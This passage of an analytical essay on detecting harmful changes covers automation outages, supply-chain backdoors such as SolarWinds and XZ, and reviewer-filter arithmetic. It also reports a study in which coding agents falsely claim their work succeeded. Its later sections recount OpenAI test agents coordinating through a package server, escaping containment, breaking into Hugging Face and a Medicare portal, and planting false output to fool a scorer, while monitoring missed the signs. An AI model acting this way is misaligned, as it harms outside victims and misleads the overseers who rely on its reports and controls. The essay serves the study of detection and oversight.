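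One of the repairs caused another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic) describes a program meant to replace the manual removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The program queried a server for the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value empty in the request, so the server returned every customer's blocks. The program began deleting them and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it, 50 minutes after the first ones disappeared.

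Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what would happen if the program acted without a customer's request. A person doing the job by hand would have looked at the list of 4,306 deletions and probably been suspicious. Cloudflare was replacing manual work because it has its own risks, but automation also removed this human review.

### Automation that undoes a repair

During the November outage, Cloudflare's engineers had to stop the software from making new files before replacing the bad one. Otherwise, it would have sent out another bad file within five minutes.

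Engineers often face a version of this problem because many systems work from a declared state, a written description of how the system should look. For example, it might require ten running copies of a program and allow only certain addresses to connect to them. A program called a controller repeatedly compares the real system with this description and corrects any difference. If a copy crashes at night, the controller starts another without waking anyone. If an intruder manually opens a connection in the firewall, the controller closes it.

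But a controller can't distinguish the intruder's change from an engineer's emergency fix. Suppose an engineer sees someone copying data to an outside address. She adds a firewall rule blocking the address, watches the traffic stop, and moves on to the infected server. Her rule is not in the declaration, so the controller removes it on its next pass. If the controller makes a pass every five minutes, a fix like hers lasts two and a half minutes on average.

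The controller will log that it found an unauthorised rule and restored the approved ones. The entry will be accurate, and the system will appear to be working properly. Unless the engineer checks the firewall again, she will believe the theft has stopped.

To make the block last, she has to change the declaration. That may require a colleague's approval and a pipeline run, neither of which is quick at that hour. She can also pause the controller, but then it stops correcting the intruder's changes as well. If she forgets to restart it, the system can drift from its declaration for weeks.

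Engineers sometimes have to switch off automatic corrections because the corrections are causing problems. During AWS's October outage, software tested the equipment that spreads traffic among servers and took it out of service if it failed. New servers were coming into use before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment kept failing the test. The software removed it each time and put it back when it passed. To stop this, engineers had to know that the automatic removal existed and how to turn it off. They kept it off for about four and a half hours, until the rest of the system had recovered.

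Declared states are still useful because they give engineers something to return to in an emergency, as long as the engineers remember that the controller will keep restoring the same state. In the February outage, Cloudflare had no separate declared state for customers' addresses, because a single database held both what customers had asked for and what the network was doing. Tuber and Trumic say that this made the damage harder to undo, since engineers had to work from old copies of the database and could not just compare the intended state with the real one. Cloudflare now plans to separate the two.

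### What coding agents report about their own work

A controller logs its actions, but an AI agent also writes a summary of them in ordinary sentences. A developer who doesn't read the code has to rely on that summary, and she has a strong reason not to read it all. Tang and colleagues cite a study of about 6,000 sessions with coding agents that counted more than 355,000 actions, such as editing a file or running a command, or almost 60 per session. Only 44% of the code the agents wrote survived into the final saved versions, so if a developer read everything, more than half of what she read would be code that she or the agent was about to throw away.

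Tang and colleagues studied how agents go wrong in practice by examining 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. They had a language model look for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass threw out almost half of the results because the conversation did not support them. Human experts then checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of that sample genuine.

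In 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600, the agent inaccurately reported its own work. Typically, it reported that a feature worked, and the developer tried it and found that it didn't. In other cases, it reported a successful test, upload or installation, and the next message showed that there had been none. In more than a quarter of these episodes, the agent also reported meeting a developer's requirement that it had visibly not met.

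The 22.58% figure is the share of episodes in which a developer objected to something that involved a false report, not the share of all agents' reports that are false. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 reports and the developer complains 20 times. If about a fifth of those complaints concern a false report, the developer has caught four false reports in 1,000.

No one knows how many false reports went uncaught, because a developer who believes one has no reason to object to it. The study therefore misses the cases that matter most here, in which a false report becomes the accepted account of what changed.

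Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, developers objected to agents less often per message they sent, so inaccurate reports may have become rarer even as their share grew. When the researchers analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either group. Some of the rise may reflect the growing use of command-line agents, for which the share is higher (26.66%, against 20.36% for code-editor agents).

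Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of almost half of the inaccurate reports from the conversation. They usually saw an agent report a task as complete when it had finished only part of it or had not checked the result. The study does not show that agents conceal their mistakes on purpose, but a developer who acts on an inaccurate report is equally misinformed whatever the cause.

Agents can also make changes that nobody asked for, which happened in about one episode in ten. Some agents took a question about the code as permission to edit it, and others turned a small request into a much larger one. These changes are unintended even if the agent describes them correctly, because the developer has to notice an item in the summary that she had no reason to expect.

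In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only time and some trust in the agent. Tang and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the agents are safe, because it was usually the developers who prevented anything worse. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3%. Most conversations ended without showing how the problem was resolved, so the true figure could be different. The developers in these sessions were at least present and reading, whereas an agent that works overnight in a pipeline may have nobody there to object.

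### If a change is in the log, is it hidden?

An engineer could object that most of these changes were not hidden. The companies later reconstructed what had happened, often to the minute, which they could hardly have done without good records.

Logs do help, especially when a fault appears soon after the change that caused it. Cloudflare's first errors came 23 minutes after the permission change. At a company that makes 400 changes a day, evenly spread, only six or seven would fall within 23 minutes, and an engineer could check them while colleagues were still discussing a possible attack.

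The list is much less useful when a fault has been dormant. CrowdStrike's mismatch was introduced in February but caused no trouble until July, and the same company would make about 40,000 changes on the working days in between. A list of recent changes would have quickly shown CrowdStrike which file to withdraw, but not why a file that had passed its checks crashed the machines. At AWS, a list of changes made by people would not have included the cause.

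How easy a change is to notice also depends on who is looking and how much time they have. An investigator with a week and access to every system can find changes that an analyst with five minutes would miss. For example, the log may show that the backups moved to a new storage company on Monday night, but identify the company only by name. If the analyst's alert shows only a numeric address, she can search the log for that address, find nothing, and reasonably conclude that nobody at her company made the change.

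## What this does to the detection of malware and unintended changes

Someone has to know what is normal to recognize an abnormal change. The analyst can't tell whether the alert about the backups indicates a theft unless she knows where the files should go.

Some standards of comparison are the same everywhere. A program that encrypts every document on a laptop and leaves a ransom note is malicious at any company, so a security vendor can write one detection rule for all its customers. Other standards depend on what a particular company intended. The new backup address doesn't itself show whether the company chose it, a pipeline introduced it by mistake, or an intruder put it there. To find out, the company needs someone who remembers the decision or a record of it that an intruder couldn't have altered.

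Vendors keep general detection rules up to date even when a SOC's analysts have forgotten much of what they knew. But vendors cannot tell analysts what their own company recently changed. Without that knowledge, analysts may also mistake an internal change for an attack, as Cloudflare's engineers did when a colleague's change took websites down.

Software can learn some of the local habits by itself. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) of Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, recommends detection models that flag deviations from an established baseline. But a learned baseline records what has been usual, which may not be what anyone intended. If an intruder was already copying files when the software began to learn, the baseline will include that activity. And where pipelines make 400 changes a day, the software has to allow many new patterns or it will constantly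 flag legitimate changes.

An attacker who knows this will try to make his change look like the routine output of a trusted machine.

### A backdoor that is not in the source code

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic account in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a compiler he had altered to add a backdoor whenever it translated Unix's login program, so that the finished program accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the login program's source code would find nothing wrong with it.

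The alteration would still be obvious to anyone who read the compiler's source code. But an older copy of the compiler translates this code into each new copy. Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and put both alterations into the new copy. He could then delete them from the source, and every later compiler built from it would still contain the backdoor.

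In this situation, a skilled, careful and unhurried reviewer can still approve the backdoor, because the code she reads differs from what the machine will run. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have chosen any other program that handles programs. In a modern pipeline, such programs include the tools that fetch components, build the product and sign it, and now the AI agents that write the code.

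Thompson's advice was to trust only code that you wrote entirely yourself, which nobody can follow. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, he later confirmed that he had carried out the attack inside his organisation. Someone in another department reportedly noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the backdoor. This account is second-hand, but if it's true, it offers a more useful lesson, because knowing how big a file should be was enough to expose a backdoor that no amount of reading the source would have revealed.

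### SolarWinds and the second phone

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the system that built Orion and inserted a backdoor there, so customers received it in a genuine update signed by SolarWinds. The release notes, quoted in WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, described bug fixes and better performance. According to a SolarWinds timeline that Microsoft cites, the intruders compiled the working backdoor at the end of February 2020.

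The signature was accurate, since the update came from SolarWinds. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that fewer than 18,000 customers may have installed it. The US and UK governments later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023) says the intruders then broke into the systems of far fewer of those customers.

Several organisations saw symptoms of the backdoor in SolarWinds's Orion software before anyone found it, but the symptoms did not lead them to the cause. Holland & Knight's *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (2024) recounts that the US Trustee Program, which oversees bankruptcy cases, and the security company Palo Alto Networks each told SolarWinds in 2020 about suspicious activity involving Orion. SolarWinds could not find the cause. SecurityWeek describes a think tank that the group behind the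 backdoor attacked through Orion in June and July of that year.

FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, was the company that found the intrusion. In late November, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Kevin Mandia, the chief executive, later told Congress that this looked little like an attack, since such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* quotes him as saying that the alert started out as "severity-zero" and that the intruder was using the network just as employees do.

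FireEye asked the employee whether he had registered a new phone, and he said no.

The log correctly recorded that his account had registered a phone, but only he knew that he hadn't done it. Asking him was also quick. By the checking rule, a two-minute question is worth asking even if only one such alert in 1,200 hides an attack that would cause 40 hours of lost time. Software could have sent him the question automatically, and at a company with thousands of employees it probably should, as long as the message doesn't go to the phone the intruder has just registered.

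The investigation after the phone call took rare skills. More than 100 FireEye employees worked on it, almost around the clock. They compared what they found with a catalogue of traces from 17 years of earlier investigations and concluded that a state was behind the intrusion. They still didn't know how the intruders had got in. After following up nearly every other lead, they decided to take the Orion software apart, turning the finished program back into something a person could read. Mandia said this required people who understood malicious code and could read assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. A Mandiant executive said they had gone through 50,000 lines of code (Bloomberg Law, *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack*, 2020).

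FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December, more than nine months after the intruders had compiled the backdoor. Mandia had an obvious interest in promoting his company's expertise, but SolarWinds also reported in its own filings that FireEye found the malicious code. Few programmers need to read a compiler's output in a normal week.

### XZ and the idle computer

In early 2024, someone put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of free programs for compressing files. Many versions of Linux load part of XZ Utils into the SSH server, which administrators use to log in to distant machines, so the backdoor could have given an attacker access to a great many computers at once.

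The contributor responsible, who used the name Jia Tan, had done useful work on the project for about two years. Lasse Collin had long maintained XZ alone, in his own time, and other people, possibly invented, pressed him to hand over control. Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in files that looked like test data. Another necessary piece was in the packaged releases but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally read the code. Someone who read only the repository would therefore have missed it, as in Thompson's lecture.

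Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the XZ backdoor. He measured logins taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, but only after he had started to investigate, and he then used the delay to tell whether the backdoor was active. He explains this in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), correcting the popular story that a half-second login delay first made him suspicious.

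He had been testing a small improvement to the database and had shut down everything else on the machine to avoid disturbing his measurements, but the SSH server kept using the processor in short bursts. It was receiving the usual login attempts from strangers on the internet, which failed at once and should have used almost no processor time. He ran a profiler, a tool that shows which parts of a program are taking up the time. It should have named the functions involved, but it gave no function names for most of the processor time.

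In *A backdoor in xz*, andresfreund (2024) wrote that he then remembered an odd warning from valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. It had appeared in his automated database tests a few weeks earlier, after some package updates. He also knew that a compiler normally produces the same output from the same input, but when he rebuilt XZ, one file came out about 50 kilobytes larger than before.

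Each of these oddities could have had an innocent explanation, and Freund considered several. He first thought the fault lay with Debian, the version of Linux he was using. In his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund stressed that he was not a security researcher. But he had a precise idea of how an idle machine, a profiler and a compiler ought to behave from working on many different layers of software.

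He also acknowledged that he had been lucky. With a web browser open, he might not have noticed the bursts. He had switched off a feature that temporarily speeds up the processor, which made the bursts last longer. The attacker had released a second version in early March, probably to stop the backdoor from crashing some systems, so some of the symptoms were already disappearing. Freund published his warning on 29 March, about five weeks after the backdoor first appeared. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux, and LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* suggested that nobody had yet used the backdoor.

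Valgrind correctly reported a symptom before Freund noticed one, but its report was one test message among many until he had a reason to connect it with XZ. Mark W. (2024), a valgrind developer, responded to the discovery by asking people to always investigate the tool's memory errors. That would be difficult at a company with thousands of such messages a day.

### When the readings are false

Freund had a profiler he could trust, but the operators of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz saw false readings on their screens. Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010, interfered with the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium, and played back recorded readings from normal operation to the control room. The operators may have known what normal readings looked like, but that would not have helped them spot the interference on their screens, because the readings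 shown there were normal.

Pilots could usually tell from the aircraft's movement when the flight computer did something unexpected. The plant's operators also had physical evidence, because centrifuges were breaking. But that centrifuge model broke often anyway, so a few more failures were weak evidence of sabotage. An antivirus company in Belarus found the malware after a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. The restarts were unrelated to the control room readings.

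Knowing what is normal therefore helps only if the operator also has an observation that the attacker doesn't control. A second gauge wired through the same computer would have shown the same false numbers. An intruder who controls a server can mislead SOC analysts in much the same way by editing the server's logs, unless the server has already sent copies somewhere the intruder can't reach.

### The cases nobody found

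These stories are all about backdoors that someone caught, so we can't tell from them how many backdoors curious experts miss. Thompson's compiler grew by a byte, the intruders at FireEye registered a phone, and Jia Tan's code was slow, but a more careful attacker might have left no such clue. Thomas Roccia, a Microsoft security researcher who appeared on the podcast with Freund, wondered how many similar backdoors remain undetected.

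Freund was less gloomy, saying that people had caught other attempts earlier and that only about ten projects would give an attacker as much access through SSH as XZ did. Famous cases also underrepresent the successes of automated scanning, because an attack that a routine scan blocks on the first day rarely gets much publicity. They show that one person's knowledge can be decisive, but not how often it is.

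Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives figures on a larger number of cases, though these are again a selected sample, drawn from the company's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025.

| Who first told the victim | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 43% | 52% |
| An outside organisation | 43% | 34% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% |

(The 2024 figure for attackers is the remainder after subtracting the other two.) Attackers who want a ransom have to announce themselves, so such cases are weak evidence of anyone's ability to detect intrusions. Excluding those cases, victims found 60% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 50% the year before. That is progress, but Mandiant doesn't say how much of it came from people and how much from software.

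In 2025, the median intruder stayed for 14 days before the victim learned of the intrusion, up from 11 days in 2024 but far below the 146 days that Fixed Intel gives for 2015. Some of the long-term improvement may come from ransomware, because a criminal who demands money after a week reveals the intrusion himself. According to longform.social, the median in 2025 was nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 when an outsider told them. The intrusions that victims can find are presumably the easier ones to detect, so the 16-day difference doesn't show how much time better internal detection would save.

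Spies, who have no reason to reveal themselves, stayed a median of 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases. Cases involving one stealthy backdoor, BRICKSTORM, averaged 393 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. Mandiant worries that investigators can then no longer see how the intruder got in, but the deletion is also a problem for detection. In more than half of the espionage cases, software that learns what is normal from the last 90 days of logs would eventually be learning only from days when the intruder was already there.

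These figures cover only detected intrusions. They exclude any that began in 2025 and are still going on undetected, so the true typical stay must be longer, but nobody knows by how much.

### A reviewer behind a filter

Suppose a company's pipelines make 10,000 changes, one of which is harmful. A filter catches 90% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average it flags about 101 changes, and fewer than 1% of those are harmful. The SOC's alert filter had the same problem, known as the base-rate fallacy. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising it.

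A reviewer now examines the flagged changes and recognises a harmful one half the time. Her chance of stopping it is

0.9 × 0.5 = 45%.

If the company had blocked everything the filter flagged, it would have caught a harmful change 90% of the time. The reviewer's job is to let through the 100 harmless changes that were flagged, but she also lets through half of the harmful ones that reach her. More training would bring the share of harmful changes caught closer to 90% but never above it, because she never sees the 10% that the filter missed.

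In a different arrangement, the reviewer examines all 10,000 changes without seeing the filter's verdict, and the company blocks a change if either of them objects. A harmful change then gets through only if both miss it, so the chance of stopping it is

1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 95%.

This assumes that she recognises half of the harmful changes that the filter missed, the same share as of the others. But a change that gets past the filter because it looks routine may fool her for the same reason. The table shows what happens if she still recognises half of all harmful changes, but more or less than half of those that the filter missed.

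| Share of the filter's misses that she recognises | She sees only flagged changes | She sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% | 91% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% |
| 90% | 41% | 99% |

If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the filter, she catches nothing extra by reading everything. She is most valuable when she has information the filter lacks, such as where the backups go. A reviewer who learned her job mainly from the filter's verdicts, or who sees the same risk score before deciding, will tend towards the top row. So will a second AI model trained on much the same data as the first.

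Most companies also don't have the time to review every change. At 15 minutes each, 101 changes take about 25 hours and 10,000 take 2,500. The reviewer is also unlikely to keep catching 50% of harmful changes while reading thousands of harmless ones in a row. She could spend another 25 hours on 100 unflagged changes picked at random, but if the filter missed the harmful change, she would have only a 1% chance of seeing it. The extra work would raise the chance of stopping that change by 0.05 percentage points. Random checks are useful for discouraging attackers and for measuring the filter's performance over many months, but they are unlikely to find one particular change.

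### When the machine is the better detector

If the filter catches 90% and the reviewer 50%, her fading skills may not matter much. The strongest recent evidence for this view comes from automated searches for software flaws. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a competition for programs that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' programs found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and 18 real ones. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project, whose encryption software protects much of the internet's traffic, announced 12 flaws, all found by AISLE, a company that searches code with AI. Some dated from the 1990s, even though experts had been reading that code for more than two decades.

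Machines also find malicious code quickly. In September 2025 an attacker took over several very popular JavaScript packages, and automatic monitoring at Aikido, a security company, detected the tampered versions the same day. The SolarWinds backdoor, by contrast, had gone undetected for more than nine months. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

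So for some kinds of detection, the loss of human skill probably does little harm, and a company that insisted on human code readers instead of these tools would be less safe. But the flaws in OpenSSL were errors by a general standard: a program that writes past the end of its memory is wrong whatever its owner wanted. Software can search for that kind of error in any code without information about the company that runs it, though it can't determine from the code alone whether the company meant to move its backups.

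The successes are also counts of what the tools found, so they don't show how much the tools missed. The evidence is even thinner for SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small part of the research on alert screening had tested its systems in real operations, and they complain that there is little proof that the many sophisticated designs keep working there.

XZ falls somewhere in between. Nobody wants a secret way into their SSH server, so it was wrong by a general standard, but the attacker had hidden it well. A program that compared the packaged release with the public repository would have found an extra piece without knowing anything about malware. However, the packages of many honest projects differ from their repositories too, so somebody would have had to know which differences were normal for XZ. (Reproducible builds, which let outsiders repeat a build and compare the results,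 are meant to remove some of that doubt.)

How much lost skill reduces detection also depends on who makes the final decision. Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful changes, and the reviewer's recognition rate falls from 50% to 25%. If either she or the filter can block a change, detection falls from 95% to 92.5%, which a company could easily make up for with a slightly better filter. If the filter only flags changes and she decides whether to block them, detection falls from 45% to 22.5%, and even a perfect filter would only raise it to 25%.

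This favours letting the filter's verdict stand. The company would then block about 100 harmless changes for every harmful one it stops, and some of the harmless ones would be urgent patches. Somebody has to release them, but even a malware expert can't tell from the code alone whether a change was intended. By then the quickest way to find out may be to ask the person whose name is on the change, as FireEye did, though there may be nobody to ask if an AI agent made it overnight.

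## What OpenAI knew of its own agents before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's staff had seen agents do some of the same things in May, June and early July, and a dated record shows what they saw before the break-in and how they interpreted it.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI ran it in closed environments and switched off some safeguards so the results would show the model's full ability. The agents weren't supposed to communicate with each other, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal server, Artifactory. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

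### What staff saw and what they did

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training. An agent needed a file it couldn't get and left a note on the Artifactory server asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The report doesn't mention any action by that team.

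On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. They advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Agents had held administrator rights on the server since the previous evening, but OpenAI found evidence of that only on 5 July.

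Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable. While investigating the outage, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, started a rebuilt server with the known flaws blocked, and told the manufacturer. But the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

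Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems, and responders again traced it to ExploitGym. This time they began stopping the runs, about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

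### A real alarm with a harmless explanation

The on-call staff correctly concluded on 27 June that a hacking test had set off the alert. Hacking tests can be expected to do that, so the alert was weak evidence that this one had gone wrong, just as a second phone on an employee's account was weak evidence of a breach at FireEye.

Tracing the port sweep to a test explained where it came from, but not whether anyone had intended everything else the agents were doing. They were using a message board, even though ExploitGym was supposed to keep them apart. FireEye settled that kind of question by asking the employee. Someone at OpenAI could have asked the researchers who set up the run whether the agents were meant to talk to each other, but the report doesn't say whether anyone did.

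It also gives no reasons for the advice to continue. Perhaps the staff believed the environment would contain whatever the agents did, or didn't want to waste an expensive run. Suppose stopping the run would have cost $200,000 and a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. Under the checking rule, applied to stopping, they should have stopped the run if they thought the chance of a break-in was above 1%. But OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so the staff had no earlier case from which to estimate either the chance or the loss.

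The importance of the 27 June alert is easier to see now than it was then. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts from its hacking tests turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, the staff may have been following a policy that usually worked. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Still, the explanation that best fits the record is that the staff mistook a real alarm for a harmless one.

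### Who knew about the message board

By early July, some OpenAI staff had known about the message board for more than a week, and a team had seen an agent using one in May. The leaders handling the outage did not know. This is the clearest evidence that information did not pass between teams.

Rebuilding Artifactory was a sensible response to a break-in because it erased the old messages and closed the known way in, but it would not have removed habits that agents had learned in training. Some of the agents that ran after the restart had been trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents' more serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, had risen sharply as training went on.

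OpenAI's list of events also records three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server on 6 July, all of which failed. Three failures are weak evidence that the repair had worked. Laplace's rule gives a one-in-five chance that the next attempt would succeed, even if the agents kept trying the same thing, which they had no reason to do.

A leader who knew that agents had been passing messages for eight weeks might have asked why before approving the restart, or might have agreed with the on-call staff, who knew about the board and still let the run continue. Poor communication explains why the people in charge didn't know about the messages, but we can't tell whether knowing would have changed their decision.

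OpenAI may also have had no team responsible for pursuing the question. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a result of models resorting to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend. A security team that finds an intruder's account will naturally ask how the intruder got in and how to keep him out, but it is up to the people who train a model to ask why it keeps looking for a way to contact other models. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must take part in such cases and who may stop a run.

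### Too much to read, or nobody reading

The best figures on the volume of activity come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

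Around 63,000 of the items identified were ordinary messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 175 hours, so one person could not have kept up even by reading day and night.

But nobody had to read them all. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the traffic concerned the attack on Hugging Face, so someone who picked ten items at random would have had a better than 99.9% chance of seeing at least one about it. They might not have understood it, because the agents wrote in a dense shorthand that the investigators also had trouble reading. Random checks are a poor way to find one harmful change among 10,000, but they work very well when more than half of the items concern the problem. Volume also can't explain the decisions in May and June, because people had already found the message board.

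Missing monitoring better explains the days after the restart. OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but the company had focused it on agents that helped staff write code, not on research runs. The company's list of key events includes no alert between the restart on 7 July and 19 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

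That claim is plausible, though OpenAI revised the monitoring after it knew what had happened. And a page would only have reached people in the same position as those on 27 June, who got an alert, found the cause and let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule therefore also expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June should have paused the run, because the alarm was real.

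The delay between noticing a problem and stopping it can itself cause harm. In the five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. A later case suggests that such delays continued after the first improvements. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's account of a training run on 20 September. The state alleges, though no court has tested the claim, that OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had left its closed environment, but that the run went on for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

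### Was it automation bias?

The record doesn't support calling this incident automation bias. OpenAI was testing the agents, and nobody was relying on their advice. The aid was the monitoring tool, which raised correct alarms on 27 June and 5 July. Staff didn't ignore the alarms, so this wasn't disuse either. They investigated both, though after the first they decided to do less than it might have suggested.

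The quiet period after 7 July is harder to classify. If staff took the lack of alerts to mean nothing was wrong, they made an omission error. But confirming that error would require knowing how closely they would have watched the agents without the tool, which OpenAI's account doesn't cover. They may also have been complacent, but OpenAI doesn't say how often anyone checked the runs.

### What the outside investigators could check

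The people who investigated the incident faced a more obvious risk of automation bias. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it.

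Wijk and colleagues found that the model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change an innocent-looking description. The model's analysis did not make clear that the change was malicious and its description deceptive. The researchers warn that their anecdotes may therefore be too charitable to the agents, or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were. They saw no specific case of the model deliberately misleading them, but couldn't rule it out.

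Wijk and colleagues discovered some of their early mistakes only when they returned. They had first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. On the first two visits they had worked from about 285 transcripts. OpenAI later tried to trace some 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and could match only a quarter of them to agents in that set. The investigators estimated that the larger set supplied for the third visit covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even so, about 7% of the transcripts contained some false output that agents had planted while testing ways to fool the automated scorer.

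OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own detection and response, which is its most important limit here. Almost all of the data came from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it can't confirm what OpenAI's staff knew in May or why they let the run continue in June, and the main source on both questions is OpenAI itself.

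The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* disputes part of OpenAI's account. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. Neither word describes 27 June very well, when staff saw the signs, investigated and misjudged them. The complaint also says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own tool raised the alarm on 19 July, and the two companies made the connection the next day after OpenAI got in touch. In both accounts, OpenAI did not know about the break-in until after Hugging Face had announced it.

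CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the allegation about the missed signs.

### How long other break-ins took to surface

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives most of the dates, and Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) shows that the breach was public by 24 September.

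| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned that its agents had done it | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The break-in became public | 16 July | By 24 September |
| OpenAI's part in it became public | 21 July | By 24 September |

OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. It took between 44 and 74 days to recognise the same of the Medicare break-in, depending on when in August it found out, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. Slow detection therefore explains only part of the 84 days between the break-in and the notification. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying the government, and that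 waiting had been a mistake.

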